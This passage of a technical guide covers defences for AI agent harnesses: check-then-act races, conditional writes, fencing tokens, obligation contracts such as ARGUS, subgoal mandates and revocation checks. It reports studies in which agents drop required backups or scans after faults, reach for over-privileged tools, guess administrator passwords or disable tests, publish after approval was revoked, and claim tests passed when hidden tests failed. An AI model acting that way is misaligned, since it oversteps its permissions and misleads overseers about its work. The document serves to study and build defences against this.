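The check was added to a sample agent from OpenAI, and each of the 14 cases was run ten times. The agent failed in every case without the check and in none with it. Without the check, a prompt warning the model about page changes made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

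The validation and the click are separate commands, so the page can still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between them. In tests of whether an attacker could hit this window, the page was set to change either exactly 13 seconds after the agent's observation or at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds after it. The attack succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with the fixed time and 3 of 1,000 with the random one.

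In their model of the attack, this protection weakens as planning time becomes more predictable. If planning takes between a and b seconds, with every duration equally likely, and the remaining window is w seconds long, the attacker's best chance of success is w/(b − a). With the figures above, that is 0.13/5, or 2.6%, about ten times the measured rates. An attacker can also try many times. At 0.2% per visit, a page visited by 1,000 agents would have about an 86% chance of catching at least one. That risk may be tolerable when the attack causes a stray click on an advertisement, but not when it causes a large payment.

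The check also cancels actions after harmless changes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't measure how often it happens. On a site that refreshes its advertisements every few seconds, the agent might rarely get to act. And the check can't detect a price that has changed on the seller's server but not yet on the page.

A simpler design compares the agent's observation with the most recent one on record. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across devices, tested such a guard on a browser. The guard rejected an action if a newer observation was on record than the one the agent had used. When the page changed but nobody recorded a new observation, the guard let the stale action through in every attempt. There were only a few attempts, but the result is expected because the guard had nothing newer to compare with. A useful check has to examine the page at the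 time the agent acts.

### Shortening the gap between two tool calls

The same problem arises between tool calls. An agent might find a free hour in a colleague's calendar and then book it after someone else has taken it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of such flaws in agents. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), found only one other study devoted to them among 39 papers on execution security, by Jiang and colleagues.

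Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 AgentDojo tasks, each with at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that in 56 of these tasks, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. They then tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the agent's model.

Tool fusing was the most effective of these defenses. A fused tool runs two calls in a row, instead of returning the first result to the model and waiting for it to choose the second call. In the tests on workplace chat, this cut the average gap between calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong call the fused calls atomic, meaning indivisible, but that is too strong, because another program can still change the data during those 0.07 seconds. Fusing also works only when the second call doesn't depend on the model's judgment of the first result. For example, an agent that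 has to read a ticket before deciding on a refund can't fuse those two steps.

The harness also has to identify which pairs to fuse, and the automatic detector missed most of them. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions in advance and labelled each ordered pair of tools as risky or not. The resulting monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned. A tool description can't show whether two calls are related in a given task. Reading a calendar and then sending a message is risky if the message confirms a free hour, but harmless if it is about something else. The human labellers could see the user's request and the whole plan.

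The third defence, rewriting the user's prompt to discourage such plans, reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Together, the three defences cut the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a small difference, roughly 8 runs against 5. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may come from the weak detector, since 14% of 55 is about 8.

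### Random changes and timed ones

How much a shorter gap helps depends on who or what causes the change. If unrelated changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one during a gap of length t is 1 − e^(−λt). At one change a minute, the chance for the 1.70-second gap is 1 − e^(−1.70/60), or about 2.8%. The table uses the same rate for the other gaps.

| Gap | Length | Chance of at least one change |
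|---|---|---|
| Two separate tool calls | 1.70 s | 2.8% |
| The same calls, fused | 0.07 s | 0.12% |
| A browsing agent's planning | 10 s | 15% |
| Between validation and click | 0.13 s | 0.22% |
| A person reading a plan for five minutes | 300 s | 99% |

Many of these changes would be harmless, so the last column overstates the danger from accidents. The danger is greater than the column shows when an attacker can choose when the change happens.

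Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested software that read a database record, checked that a planned change was safe, and then wrote the change in a separate step. When other programs changed the records at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. That rose to 45.5%, the same rate as with no check, when the researchers forced those changes to happen between the check and the write.

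A short gap is therefore a reasonable defence against accidents, but a much weaker one against someone who can trigger the agent's task or watch its progress, such as a customer whose ticket starts the job.

### Checking and writing in one operation

A conditional write checks a record and changes it in a single operation, so nothing can alter the record in between. Suppose the refund agent reads a customer's record at version 17. The harness then tells the database to update the record only if it is still at version 17. If the version is now 18, the database changes nothing and reports a failure.

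Web services can also check that a resource hasn't changed before accepting an update to it. The server gives each version of the resource a tag, the client returns the tag with its update, and the server refuses the update if the tag is out of date. HTTP has supported this since 1999, according to *S-Bus* (2026), which adapts the idea to groups of agents.

For files, the harness can compare content hashes instead of version numbers. The comparison has to cover the files that arrive. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four coding agents requested a reviewed, pinned version of a plugin but did not verify that they had received it. Vendors can fix this flaw by having the agent compare the version it received with the one it requested and stop if they differ.

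The harness, not the model, should keep the version number. Zheng and colleagues also tried letting the model include the expected version in its proposal. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of proposals. Sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version, so the write went through even though the record had changed. Across three small models, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. There were no unsafe writes when the harness supplied the number it had recorded at the time of reading. Larger models would probably copy the number more reliably, but there is no reason to depend on that.

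### Deciding which changes matter

A version check blocks the write after any change to the record, including harmless ones. If someone adds an audit note to the customer's record, its version goes from 17 to 18 and the refund fails. The alternative is to make the write conditional on the actual requirements, for example that the charge is still a duplicate and that nobody has refunded it yet. The database then applies the update only if those requirements hold at the moment of the write.

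Zheng and colleagues compared these approaches on sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation, such as deleting a file or granting a role.

| The write goes ahead only if | Harmful changes that got through | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the whole system has changed | None | 100% |
| The record's version is the same | None | 80% |
| The record still meets the stated requirements | None | None |

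The ideal-looking result in the last row covers only dangers that the researchers had written into the requirements. When they tried five others, such as an approval that had expired since the agent read it, the stated requirements missed all five. The version check caught the three that changed the record itself and missed the two that involved other tables. Stated requirements are the better choice for a builder who can list everything that makes an action unsafe. Otherwise the version check is safer, though it causes more retries.

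Retries need care because a blocked agent may attempt an unsafe write again. When the harness reported only that the version had changed and let the models read a possibly outdated copy, they retried an unsafe write after 48.2% of blocks. That fell to 1.6% when the harness named the requirement that had failed and gave the current value. The database would block these retries too, but a clear message makes them less frequent.

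Coding agents face the same choice when they edit files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's editing tool replaces one exact piece of text with another. If the file has changed since the agent read it, the edit can still go ahead as long as the old text appears exactly once in the current file. The tool then reports that the file contains other changes. This stops the agent from overwriting a colleague's work on the same lines, but not from relying on something that has changed elsewhere. For example, if a colleague changes a timeout setting from seconds to milliseconds without touching the retry code, the agent can still replace the retry code, and its new code, written for seconds, will wait a thousandth of the intended time.

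A stricter rule covers everything the agent has read. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, describe STORM, which lets several coding agents share one workspace. It records S, the set of files that an agent has read and their versions at the time. It accepts a write only if

v_read(g) = v_now(g) for every file g in S.

STORM would reject the edit to the retry code if the agent had read the file with the timeout setting. After rejecting an edit, it sends the agent the target file's current content and a list of the other files that have changed. It also briefly reserves the target file so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

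The rule works only if the harness records what the agent has read. STORM requires its agents to use one file tool. *CoAgent* (2026) reports that S-Bus, which reconstructs reads from web requests, missed 74% of the reads on a set of coding tasks. An agent that can read files through a shell will probably leave similar gaps in the record.

### Locks, leases and fencing tokens

A condition on one record can't always cover facts stored elsewhere. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, an agent tried to delete an unused file while another program was registering a job that used it. The delete operation required that no job use the file, but the database checked this before the registration was complete, and the deletion went through in all 100 trials. When both programs had to take the same lock before checking, none of the 100 trials had an unsafe deletion.

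A lock gives one program at a time the right to change something. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends that an agent take the lock before reading if wasting a model call is worse than making another agent miss its turn. The paper also found a weakness in designs that check for changes only when an agent writes. In 3 of 100 sessions, one agent passed another a conclusion based on a ticket that changed after the first agent read it. The first agent had written nothing, so no check ran.

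An agent that crashes or waits for hours while holding a lock would block everyone else. A lease solves this by expiring after a set time. But the agent may carry on without noticing that its lease has expired, so the system attaches a fencing token to each lease, a number higher than any issued before.

Suppose the payment agent takes a ten-minute lease on deployments at 11:00 and receives token 41. Its tests hang. At 11:12 another team's agent takes a new lease with token 42 and starts its own release. At 11:15 the first agent's tests finish, and it sends the deployment service a request with token 41. The service has already accepted token 42, so it rejects the request. The service has to compare the tokens itself, because an agent that hasn't detected that its lease has expired can't be relied on to stop.

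### Claim Plane

Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, combines several of these measures for coding agents that work in parallel. Suppose one agent is repairing the retry code while another updates the currency conversion:

1. Each agent declares the exact commit it starts from and what it intends to change. Claim Plane lets both proceed if their plans are compatible, and otherwise makes one wait or plan again.
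2. An agent that is allowed to write receives a lease with a fencing token. An operating-system lock prevents a second copy of Claim Plane on the same machine from controlling the same working files.
3. Before each write, a trusted program called the broker confirms that the files still match the fingerprint it recorded after the previous write. If anything else has changed a tracked file, the broker refuses.
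4. The broker makes the change and records a new fingerprint.
5. When the work is finished, Claim Plane freezes each agent's result, runs the tests on the frozen copy, and merges exactly that patch.

The last step addresses an easily missed problem. If the tests run on a working folder that can still change, someone may merge code that differs from the code that passed.

Agents often can't predict every file they will need, so they can also list files they might change. Listing a file this way doesn't reserve it. If the agent later tries to edit the file, Claim Plane checks again for conflicts with other agents' current work before allowing the write.

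The evidence that this improves results is slight. Nikolaev ran six pairs of tasks once under each arrangement. Unrestricted parallel agents completed 2 pairs, while Claim Plane completed all 6 by making the agents in every pair take turns. Agents run one after another without Claim Plane completed 4, and the version that checks possible changes later completed 3. Nikolaev warns that the sample is too small for comparisons and presents the results only as a sign that the mechanisms work. Claim Plane also doesn't protect against changes that bypass the broker, and the current version coordinates agents only on a single machine.

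### Deploying only if the live service is unchanged

Claim Plane's checks end at the merge, so the payment company still needs one for the live service. Its deployment service already accepts only the approved commit. At approval, it can also record which version is live, which version of the database structure is in use, and the hash of the build that passed the tests. The release then goes as follows:

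1. The agent asks to deploy and receives a lease with a fencing token.
2. The service confirms that the build's hash matches the recorded one.
3. It marks the new version as current only if the live version and the database structure still match the record.
4. It updates the servers one by one, and each server refuses instructions with an older token than the last one it accepted.

In the example at the start of this section, the colleague's emergency repair changed the live version at 10:40, so the condition in step 3 fails at 11:00 and the repair stays in place. The service reports to the agent which version is now live, and the engineer can approve a new commit that includes both repairs.

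The lease is necessary because updating the servers takes several minutes, and a single conditional write can't cover all of them. Emergency repairs and changes to the database structure must go through the same service and take the same lease. If a colleague logs in to a server and changes it directly, the record of the live version will be wrong.

The condition refers to the database structure because customer payments change the data all the time. A check that nothing in the database had changed would block every release.

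### When the other side offers no such operation

All of these measures need support from the system that stores the data. A live web page doesn't let an agent attach a condition to a click. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click together with a precondition, such as the target element's identity, or briefly freeze part of the page. Until browsers do one of these, validation can only shorten the time between checking the page and acting on it.

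The same is true of many facts in another company's systems, including whether someone there has revoked a permission since the agent checked it. Zheng and colleagues tested checking a permission in a separate service and then performing the write. When a revocation arrived between the check and the write, the write still went ahead.

If a website also has a programming interface that supports conditional updates, the agent should use that instead of the page. Sometimes the builder can put the limit into the action itself. For example, an agent that may spend up to $600 on a ticket could pay with a card that declines anything above $600, so the payment fails if the price rises past the limit. If neither option exists and the action is hard to reverse, a person should make the final click. The page can still change just before a person clicks, but this is less likely because people don't need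 ten seconds to react to what is on the screen.

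## Keeping safeguards in force when the plan changes

The payment company scans every release for leaked keys before the agent deploys it. If the scanner is down when the retry fix is ready, the agent has to replan. It could wait, use another scanner, ask the engineer, or deploy without a scan. The deployment service would accept an unscanned release because the approved commit and the live version still match its records.

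An agent can lose a safeguard when it replans even if no one has planted an instruction, because the new route to the goal may leave out the protection that the failed step provided. A plan fixed in advance avoids this only if its author foresaw the failure and wrote a branch for it.

### How often agents drop a failed safeguard

Ma and colleagues wrote twelve task templates for changing files, uploading documents and querying databases. Each required a protection, such as backing up a file before changing it. They tested seven models on the templates with no faults, with random faults, and with faults aimed at the protective service, for 756 runs in all. The table covers the runs that ended normally.

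| Condition | Runs without the required protection | Runs that lost it after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 33.5% (84 of 251) | – |
| Random faults | 37.2% | 3.6% (9 of 247) |
| Targeted faults | 49.4% | 16.5% (41 of 249) |

The last column measures the danger of replanning. Its two figures differ partly because agents met the two kinds of fault at different rates. The middle column is higher because some models skipped the protection from the start. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but it had worked without one from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in all 36 of its own. None of the seven models is a leading model of late 2026, so the rates may differ for the agents companies now use.

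Of the 50 runs that lost a protection after a fault, 39 still completed the task, so a team that judges its agent only by completed tasks would count those 39 as successes. A missing backup does no visible harm until somebody needs the old file, and a missing scan does none unless the document contained a secret.

Telling the agent about the failure doesn't reliably help. In a follow-up of 1,296 runs with four models, some agents had a tool that verified signed evidence of whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs, the evidence showed that it wasn't, but the agent still planned unprotected operations. Whenever an agent lost a protection after a fault, the model had received the failure message before choosing its next step, so the agent wasn't just finishing calls it had already sent. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once and in 20 of 36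 when it could fail three times, although Qwen Plus showed no such pattern.

### Failures also push agents towards more powerful tools

An agent that replans may also choose a tool with more access than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones. Any of the six could do the job, but the narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in 5 scenarios. It switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35, even though the third was still available.

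Labelling each tool with its level of access helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. The labels cut the use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed the switch to a broad tool until the agent had tried the narrow ones. Adding an instruction to use the least access worked better. The best combination of model and prompt completed 51.1% of scenarios without a broad tool, up from 18.8%. Because even that combination failed to do so in nearly half the scenarios, the harness should withhold a broad tool until somebody agrees that the agent needs it.

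### ARGUS keeps the requirements apart from the plan

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, stores the required protections outside the plan, where the agent can't edit them. The builder writes a contract that lists the conditions, called obligations, for each sensitive action. Each obligation states what must be true without specifying which tool must make it true.

Let P be the contract, a the action the agent proposes, s the current state and E the evidence so far. The obligations that apply are O(P, a, s), and those still outstanding are

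U = {o ∈ O(P, a, s) : E does not establish o in state s}.

The action may run only when U is empty. Suppose the company asks its refund agent to send the bank a report on the double charges. The contract requires a scan for card numbers and an authorisation to send the report to the bank. ARGUS ties the scan result and the authorisation to the file's exact contents.

| Event | Valid evidence | Outstanding |
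|---|---|---|
| A manager authorises sending version 1 to the bank | Authorisation | Scan |
| The scanner fails | Authorisation | Scan |
| A second approved scanner clears version 1 | Authorisation, scan | Nothing |
| The agent deletes a column, which creates version 2 | Nothing | Authorisation, scan |

After the failure, the scan is still required, and the agent keeps the authorisation it already has. Starting a scan doesn't count as evidence. ARGUS needs a successful result or must observe the required condition itself.

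If the agent proposes a new route with several steps, ARGUS can first try it on copies of the files and evidence, checking the obligations before each step. For example, if a backup service fails, the agent could copy the file before or after editing it. Both routes use the same operations and leave a backup file, but only copying first preserves the original, so ARGUS rejects the other route. It checks the structure of database queries against an empty database. A route that passes gets a single-use identifier tied to the state in which ARGUS tested it. The trial creates no real evidence, and it doesn't show that the route will achieve what the user wanted.

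ARGUS makes its last check just before an action takes effect. It rejects the route if the state has changed since the trial, and it checks the obligations again before every real operation. Ordinary tool calls go through the same check, so an agent can't avoid it by skipping the trial or switching tools. If a step fails partway, ARGUS stops the rest and reports what it has already done.

### Blocked agents need a permitted way forward

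Ma and colleagues tested ARGUS in a separate experiment of 864 runs with four models. Of the 288 runs without enforcement, 97 lost a protection, while none of the 576 runs with enforcement did. A working gate should produce that result, because it blocks any action whose obligations have not been met. The number of tasks the agents could still finish is more informative.

The researchers gave agents the same tools and compared a gate that only refused with one that also told the agent what was missing and how to obtain it. When the protective service failed, the added guidance raised GPT-4o mini's completion rate from 9 of 35 runs to 21 of 33, and DeepSeek Flash's from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly every run even with the plain gate, and Qwen Plus improved only a little. The trial runs can't explain much of the gain, since ARGUS accepted only 23 proposed routes in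 the whole experiment and agents carried out 21 of them. A builder with limited time should therefore start with the contract, the final check and a clear refusal message, and add trial runs later.

ARGUS protects only the operations that pass through it. Even then, it is reliable only if the code connecting it to each tool tests the right condition and nothing can change between the final check and the effect. The company also has to write the contract, and if it forgets to list the key scan as a condition of deployment, ARGUS will allow an unscanned release.

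Sometimes an agent has no permitted way to finish a task and should stop, which many agents do badly. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on software repairs blocked by something in the environment, such as a read-only source folder. In 98.6% of the runs where only outside help could remove the barrier, the agent had enough evidence of this, after about 7.5 steps on average. It then made about 39 more tool calls. A few agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled tests, and every such attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

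Giving the agent a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share of runs that used up their whole budget of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share with an unsafe request after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool also led to ten premature handoffs in cases where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, so the instructions should tell the agent to retry temporary faults before handing them off.

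### When a new goal needs fresh approval

Replanning can change an agent's goal as well as the steps it takes. An agent that can't run its tests may decide it must first repair the test database, and then that it needs an administrator's account to do so. Each tool call might be on an approved list even though nobody approved the new goal.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat every new goal as a request for permission. The user first approves a structured mandate that sets out the permitted sequences of actions, the resources, the obligations and the condition for success. A new subgoal stays within the mandate if it meets these conditions:

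- It permits no sequence of actions that the mandate and its parent goal would not still permit.
- It uses no resources beyond those of its parent goal.
- It keeps every outstanding obligation, unless independent evidence shows that the agent has met it.
- Achieving it, together with the remaining work, would still achieve the parent goal.
- The check uses the current policy, state and version of the plan.

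The first condition depends on what the agent has already done. Let L be the set of action sequences that the mandate permits and t the actions so far. The permitted ways to continue are t⁻¹L, meaning every sequence that could follow t and still leave the whole sequence in L. If K_parent contains what the parent goal still allows and K_new what the new goal would allow, the condition is

K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L.

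In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent diagnosing a failed deployment may select an unreviewed version of the software and send production traffic to it, but must record a review between those two actions. If the agent changes its plan after selecting the version, the system accepts a new plan that includes the review before sending traffic. But if the agent changes its goal to "production responds" and plans to send the traffic at once, the system rejects the new goal before any traffic moves, because that sequence is not in t⁻¹L, the set of permitted continuations. A list of approved actions would have allowed it, because selecting the version and sending traffic are both on the list.

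The check has four possible outcomes:

| Decision | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The subgoal meets every condition | The agent may pursue it, and the system still checks each action |
| Deny | The subgoal definitely breaks a condition | The agent proposes another, or asks the user for a new mandate |
| Reauthorize | The policy or a relevant fact has changed since the last check | The system repeats the check and runs nothing until it passes |
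| Indeterminate | The system can't decide, for example because an observation is missing | Nothing runs until someone supplies what is missing or the user approves |

The agent therefore doesn't have to ask a person about every new subgoal. It needs fresh approval for anything the mandate doesn't include, and the system then treats the work as a new task with a new mandate. For debugging, Zhu and Wang suggest a mandate that covers reading the repository, editing a test and running code in a sandbox, but not deployment, credentials or production traffic.

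Zhu and Wang tested the system on 48 pairs of cases. In each pair, one change of plan was legitimate and the other exceeded the mandate. The system completed all 48 legitimate cases and stopped the other 48. With a simple list of approved actions instead, the agent reached a forbidden state in 33 of the cases that exceeded the mandate. A stronger baseline, which checked the full sequence of past and proposed actions, prevented every forbidden state but still allowed 11 unauthorised changes, mostly because they widened the resources or relied on an outdated check. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the rules, so the results mainly confirm that the software applies its rules correctly. The company must still turn "fix the double charges" into a structured mandate, and the design handles only one approving party per task.

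### When someone withdraws permission during a task

Suppose the engineer approves a deployment at 10:00 but withdraws the approval at 10:50, after hearing that the bank is about to change its interface. The commit, the build and the live version have not changed, so a deployment service that checks only for stale facts would still deploy at 11:00.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proposes commit-time authorisation, under which the system that makes the change checks permission in the same indivisible step as the change itself. It must find one complete justification, J, among those available. For the exact change c in the current state σ, the rule is

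there is a J such that Valid(σ, c, J).

J is valid only if the approval is still in effect, the facts it depends on are current, any required earlier work is complete, the request matches the approval, and nobody has cancelled this branch of the task.

All the conditions for an action have to be met by the same justification. Suppose an engineer gives approval A for replacing version 7 of the payment service while that version is live. A colleague then installs version 8. A second engineer gives approval B for replacing version 8, then withdraws it. Approval A is still live, and the record for B correctly names the current version. A service that checked these two facts separately would find a live approval and a current version and would deploy, even though no live approval covers replacing version 8.

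The paper also tested whether models notice such changes on their own. Five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. The table shows how many runs completed the task by making an unauthorised change when no check blocked it.

| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can query the status |
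|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's row leaves out runs its provider refused to answer. The larger models nearly always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly queried the status. A notice can also arrive too late, so the service still has to check.

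In a more realistic experiment, agents fixed a bug, ran the code's tests and published the result. In 12 runs, someone silently revoked the approval to publish to production. Without a check on that approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12, and the code passed its tests every time. With the check, none of the 12 runs reached production. In 11, the agent published to a staging system, for which it had separate approval, and in the other it stopped. The instructions had named staging as the fallback, which is sensible for a builder to do.

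The check is harder to do when one service stores approvals and another makes the change. The approval service can then issue a single-use reservation that expires after a time τ. If each service's clock is accurate to within ε, the agent can use the reservation for at most τ + 2ε after it is issued. With τ = 1 second and ε = 1 millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. A revocation during that time may have no effect, so the company should keep τ short. But if the system is slow, some reservations will then expire before legitimate actions can use them. When the paper's test system handled one request at a time, the whole process typically took about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

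ARGUS needs a similar addition. In scripted tests that included payments, its basic version rejected none of the 112 operations that relied on outdated authority, but it rejected all of them once a live check of the authority was added.

Revoking an approval also doesn't stop work that has already begun. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that in some agent frameworks, a tool call took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. An agent that replans after a timeout should therefore check whether the first attempt worked before trying again. The payment service's original bug was a failure to make this check. Joshi recommends checking for a stop before every tool call, withdrawing any open approval requests and stopping the subagents too. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that the system must deal with triggers the agent created under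 the old permission, such as a job scheduled for that night.

### A test runner fails before deployment

At 10:00 the engineer approves a commit with the retry fix, on condition that the full test suite passes before release. The approval lasts an hour. The company's contract for deployments has three obligations: the suite has passed on this exact build, the key scan has cleared it, and the approval is still live. At 10:40 the scan has cleared the build, but the test runner stops with a connection error before it runs a single test. The agent might consider these routes:

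| Route | Decision |
|---|---|
| Try the runner again | Allow, up to a fixed number of attempts |
| Run the same suite on the company's second runner | Allow, because a pass there meets the same obligation |
| Run only the new test for late bank responses | Allow, but the suite obligation remains outstanding |
| Change the test configuration so that the suite starts | Allow as a proposal; it creates a new build, which needs a new scan and approval |
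| Run the suite against the live billing database | Deny, because the mandate covers only the test database |
| Deploy and watch for errors | Deny, because the suite hasn't passed |

The agent retries twice, then switches to the second runner, where the suite passes at 10:52. That runner sends the result and the build's hash directly to the deployment service. The service confirms that all three obligations are met and releases the build. If the engineer had withdrawn the approval at 10:50, the service would have refused to release the build even though the tests passed.

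The test result shouldn't come from the agent. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents a page of rules and scored their work with hidden tests. In 11 of 36 steps, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, while the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Codex's own tests did pass, but it had followed a general rule that conflicted with the task and had written its tests to match. The 11 steps came from only four small repositories, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. They do show that an agent can report accurately on the wrong tests, which is why the company's runner should use the reviewed suite.

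If the second runner fails as well, the agent should save the fix, report it as untested and ask for help. Chen and colleagues found that when agents couldn't read the test files, only 12.1% of runs ended with the agent marking its work as unverified. Adding the handoff tool raised the share of appropriate endings to just 14.8%. In some of the other runs, the agent may have relied on tests it wrote itself. Nearly all the handoff messages for other kinds of barrier named the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had done or checked. The company's handoff form should therefore require the build's hash, the tests that ran and the tests that didn't.

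The engineer may still want to release the fix because customers are being charged twice. Someone with the authority to waive the test requirement could reasonably allow it. The waiver should name the build and the missing tests, and expire after one use so that the next release has to pass the suite again.

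## Testing and proving that the boundaries hold

The payment company now has a read-only planning phase, managed settings, a deployment service that checks approvals and a contract that still applies after replanning. Any of these could contain a mistake that nobody notices until an agent acts on it. Before release, the company should try to break each one, using a copy of the repository, a test database and a stand-in deployment service that only records requests.

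A real model is poorly suited to most of these tests because it might not attempt a forbidden call, which would leave the harness's check untested. Joshi replaces the model with a script that returns whatever tool calls the test needs. A smaller round of tests with the real model can then show how the model and the harness behave together.

### The test matrix

| What to vary | A test for the payment-service agent | Result that passes |
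|---|---|---|
| Every tool in every mode | During planning, the script tries to write a marker file through the editing tool, the shell, a subagent and an outside tool server | No marker file exists |
| Every transition from every starting mode | A session with a standing grant switches mode, resumes, forks or starts a subagent | The new mode and grants match the company's list of transitions |
| Every approval, unchanged | An engineer approves one commit, and the agent asks to deploy it | The service records one deployment of that commit |
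| Every approval, with one change | The agent asks for another commit, asks from another session, asks too late or asks twice | The service records no deployment beyond the approved one |

The tests should take their list of tools from the harness's own registry. Joshi's tests go through the registry and fail if any tool lacks an expected result, so nobody can add a tool and forget to test it. They also try every field that could hold a file path, because a check that looks only for a field named "path" will miss a tool that uses another name.

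Rules and hooks can change what a mode does, so Joshi tests every combination of rule type, mode and hook answer, both for commands the harness has marked as dangerous and for those it hasn't. The strictest refusal should always take precedence. Three rule types, Claude Code's six modes, three hook answers and the two groups of commands make 108 combinations, which are too many to check by hand but easy for a program to check.

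Transitions need testing while other work is in progress. Joshi stops a session before it sends a request, while the model is replying, while an approval prompt is open, during a slow hook, in the middle of a tool call and during a wait before a retry. Joshi runs the open-prompt and slow-hook tests thirty times each because timing faults may appear only occasionally. If someone clicks "Allow" after the stop, the call must not run. The company can test mode changes at the same points, for example by returning to planning while the classifier is still reviewing an edit.

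Changing one detail at a time helps when testing approvals, because a failure then identifies the missing check. Joshi saves an approval for an exact command, changes a single byte of it and expects a new approval prompt. The company should also test the same command in changed surroundings, for example after adding a commit hook.

The test matrix should include the unchanged approval because a harness that refused everything would pass the other tests. Joshi describes a security change that hid credential files and passed a review of what it blocked. A later test of ordinary work showed that an agent working in a subfolder could no longer read the project's own environment file. Joshi's rule is now to run a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every security change.

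### Measuring effects, and testing the tests

In three runs, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to completion each time. In another run, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but that command also finished, so a test that checked only the harness's messages would have passed in all four runs.

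A test should wait until the command could have finished, then inspect the files, the database, the network log and the deployment record. It should also record changes along the way, because an agent could make a forbidden change and undo it before the end. The agent must not be able to write to any of these records.

Tests can also miss failures. Joshi's engine can run in two ways, but the default test run covered only one, so nobody noticed that 32 recorded results and six test files were failing for the other. To find tests that can't fail, Joshi uses mutation testing, which means planting small mistakes in a throwaway copy of the harness and checking that some test catches each one. The company could delete the line that compares session identifiers in a copy of its own harness. If every test still passes, none of them covers that check.

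Joshi also measured how much of the code the tests reached. The function that runs a turn has 62 exits, and the tests together reached all of them. Tests that injected faults such as dropped connections reached 61, while a separate set of 65 scripted scenarios reached only 16. A test suite without injected faults would probably miss many of the places where a safeguard can be lost.

Millstone and colleagues run tests of this kind before they measure anything else. One test checks that reordering the policies doesn't change the decision. They then plant mistakes to see whether the tests catch them. The researchers write that good benchmark results cannot make up for a conformance failure.

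Joshi's catalogue of 83 testable statements is a good starting point for a builder's own list, but it isn't proof that a harness can meet them all. In Joshi's own harness, 56 had passed a test, 12 rested on reasoning or partial evidence, and 15 were unresolved or known to be false. Those 15 include the rule that the harness must decide refusals before it considers the mode.

### An audit of what follows "approve" and "reject"

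Most of the tests described so far look for actions that should not have happened. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, also looked for approved actions that never happened. They define two obligations:

- **Refusal safety:** after a decision, nothing the person denied takes effect, even if the agent later reverses it.
- **Bounded authorisation completeness:** every approved action that is still authorised and possible finishes within a set number of steps.

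The pending work is the set of actions that were approved in the latest decision but haven't been completed. At the end, it should contain no action that the agent was still able and allowed to carry out.

The audit began with 100 online-shop cases, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. The researchers ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They judged the outcome from the shop's records and ignored the agent's closing message.

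| Model | Approved cases completed | Rejected cases in which a denied effect occurred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The agent left seven of the 300 approved cases unfinished. In one, it cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again for approval of the second. In another, it confused the address in the customer's profile with the one on the order. Some of the others are easier to defend, such as one where the agent found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm it. Of a further 3,300 runs, all with approvals, 68 (about 2%) were unfinished.

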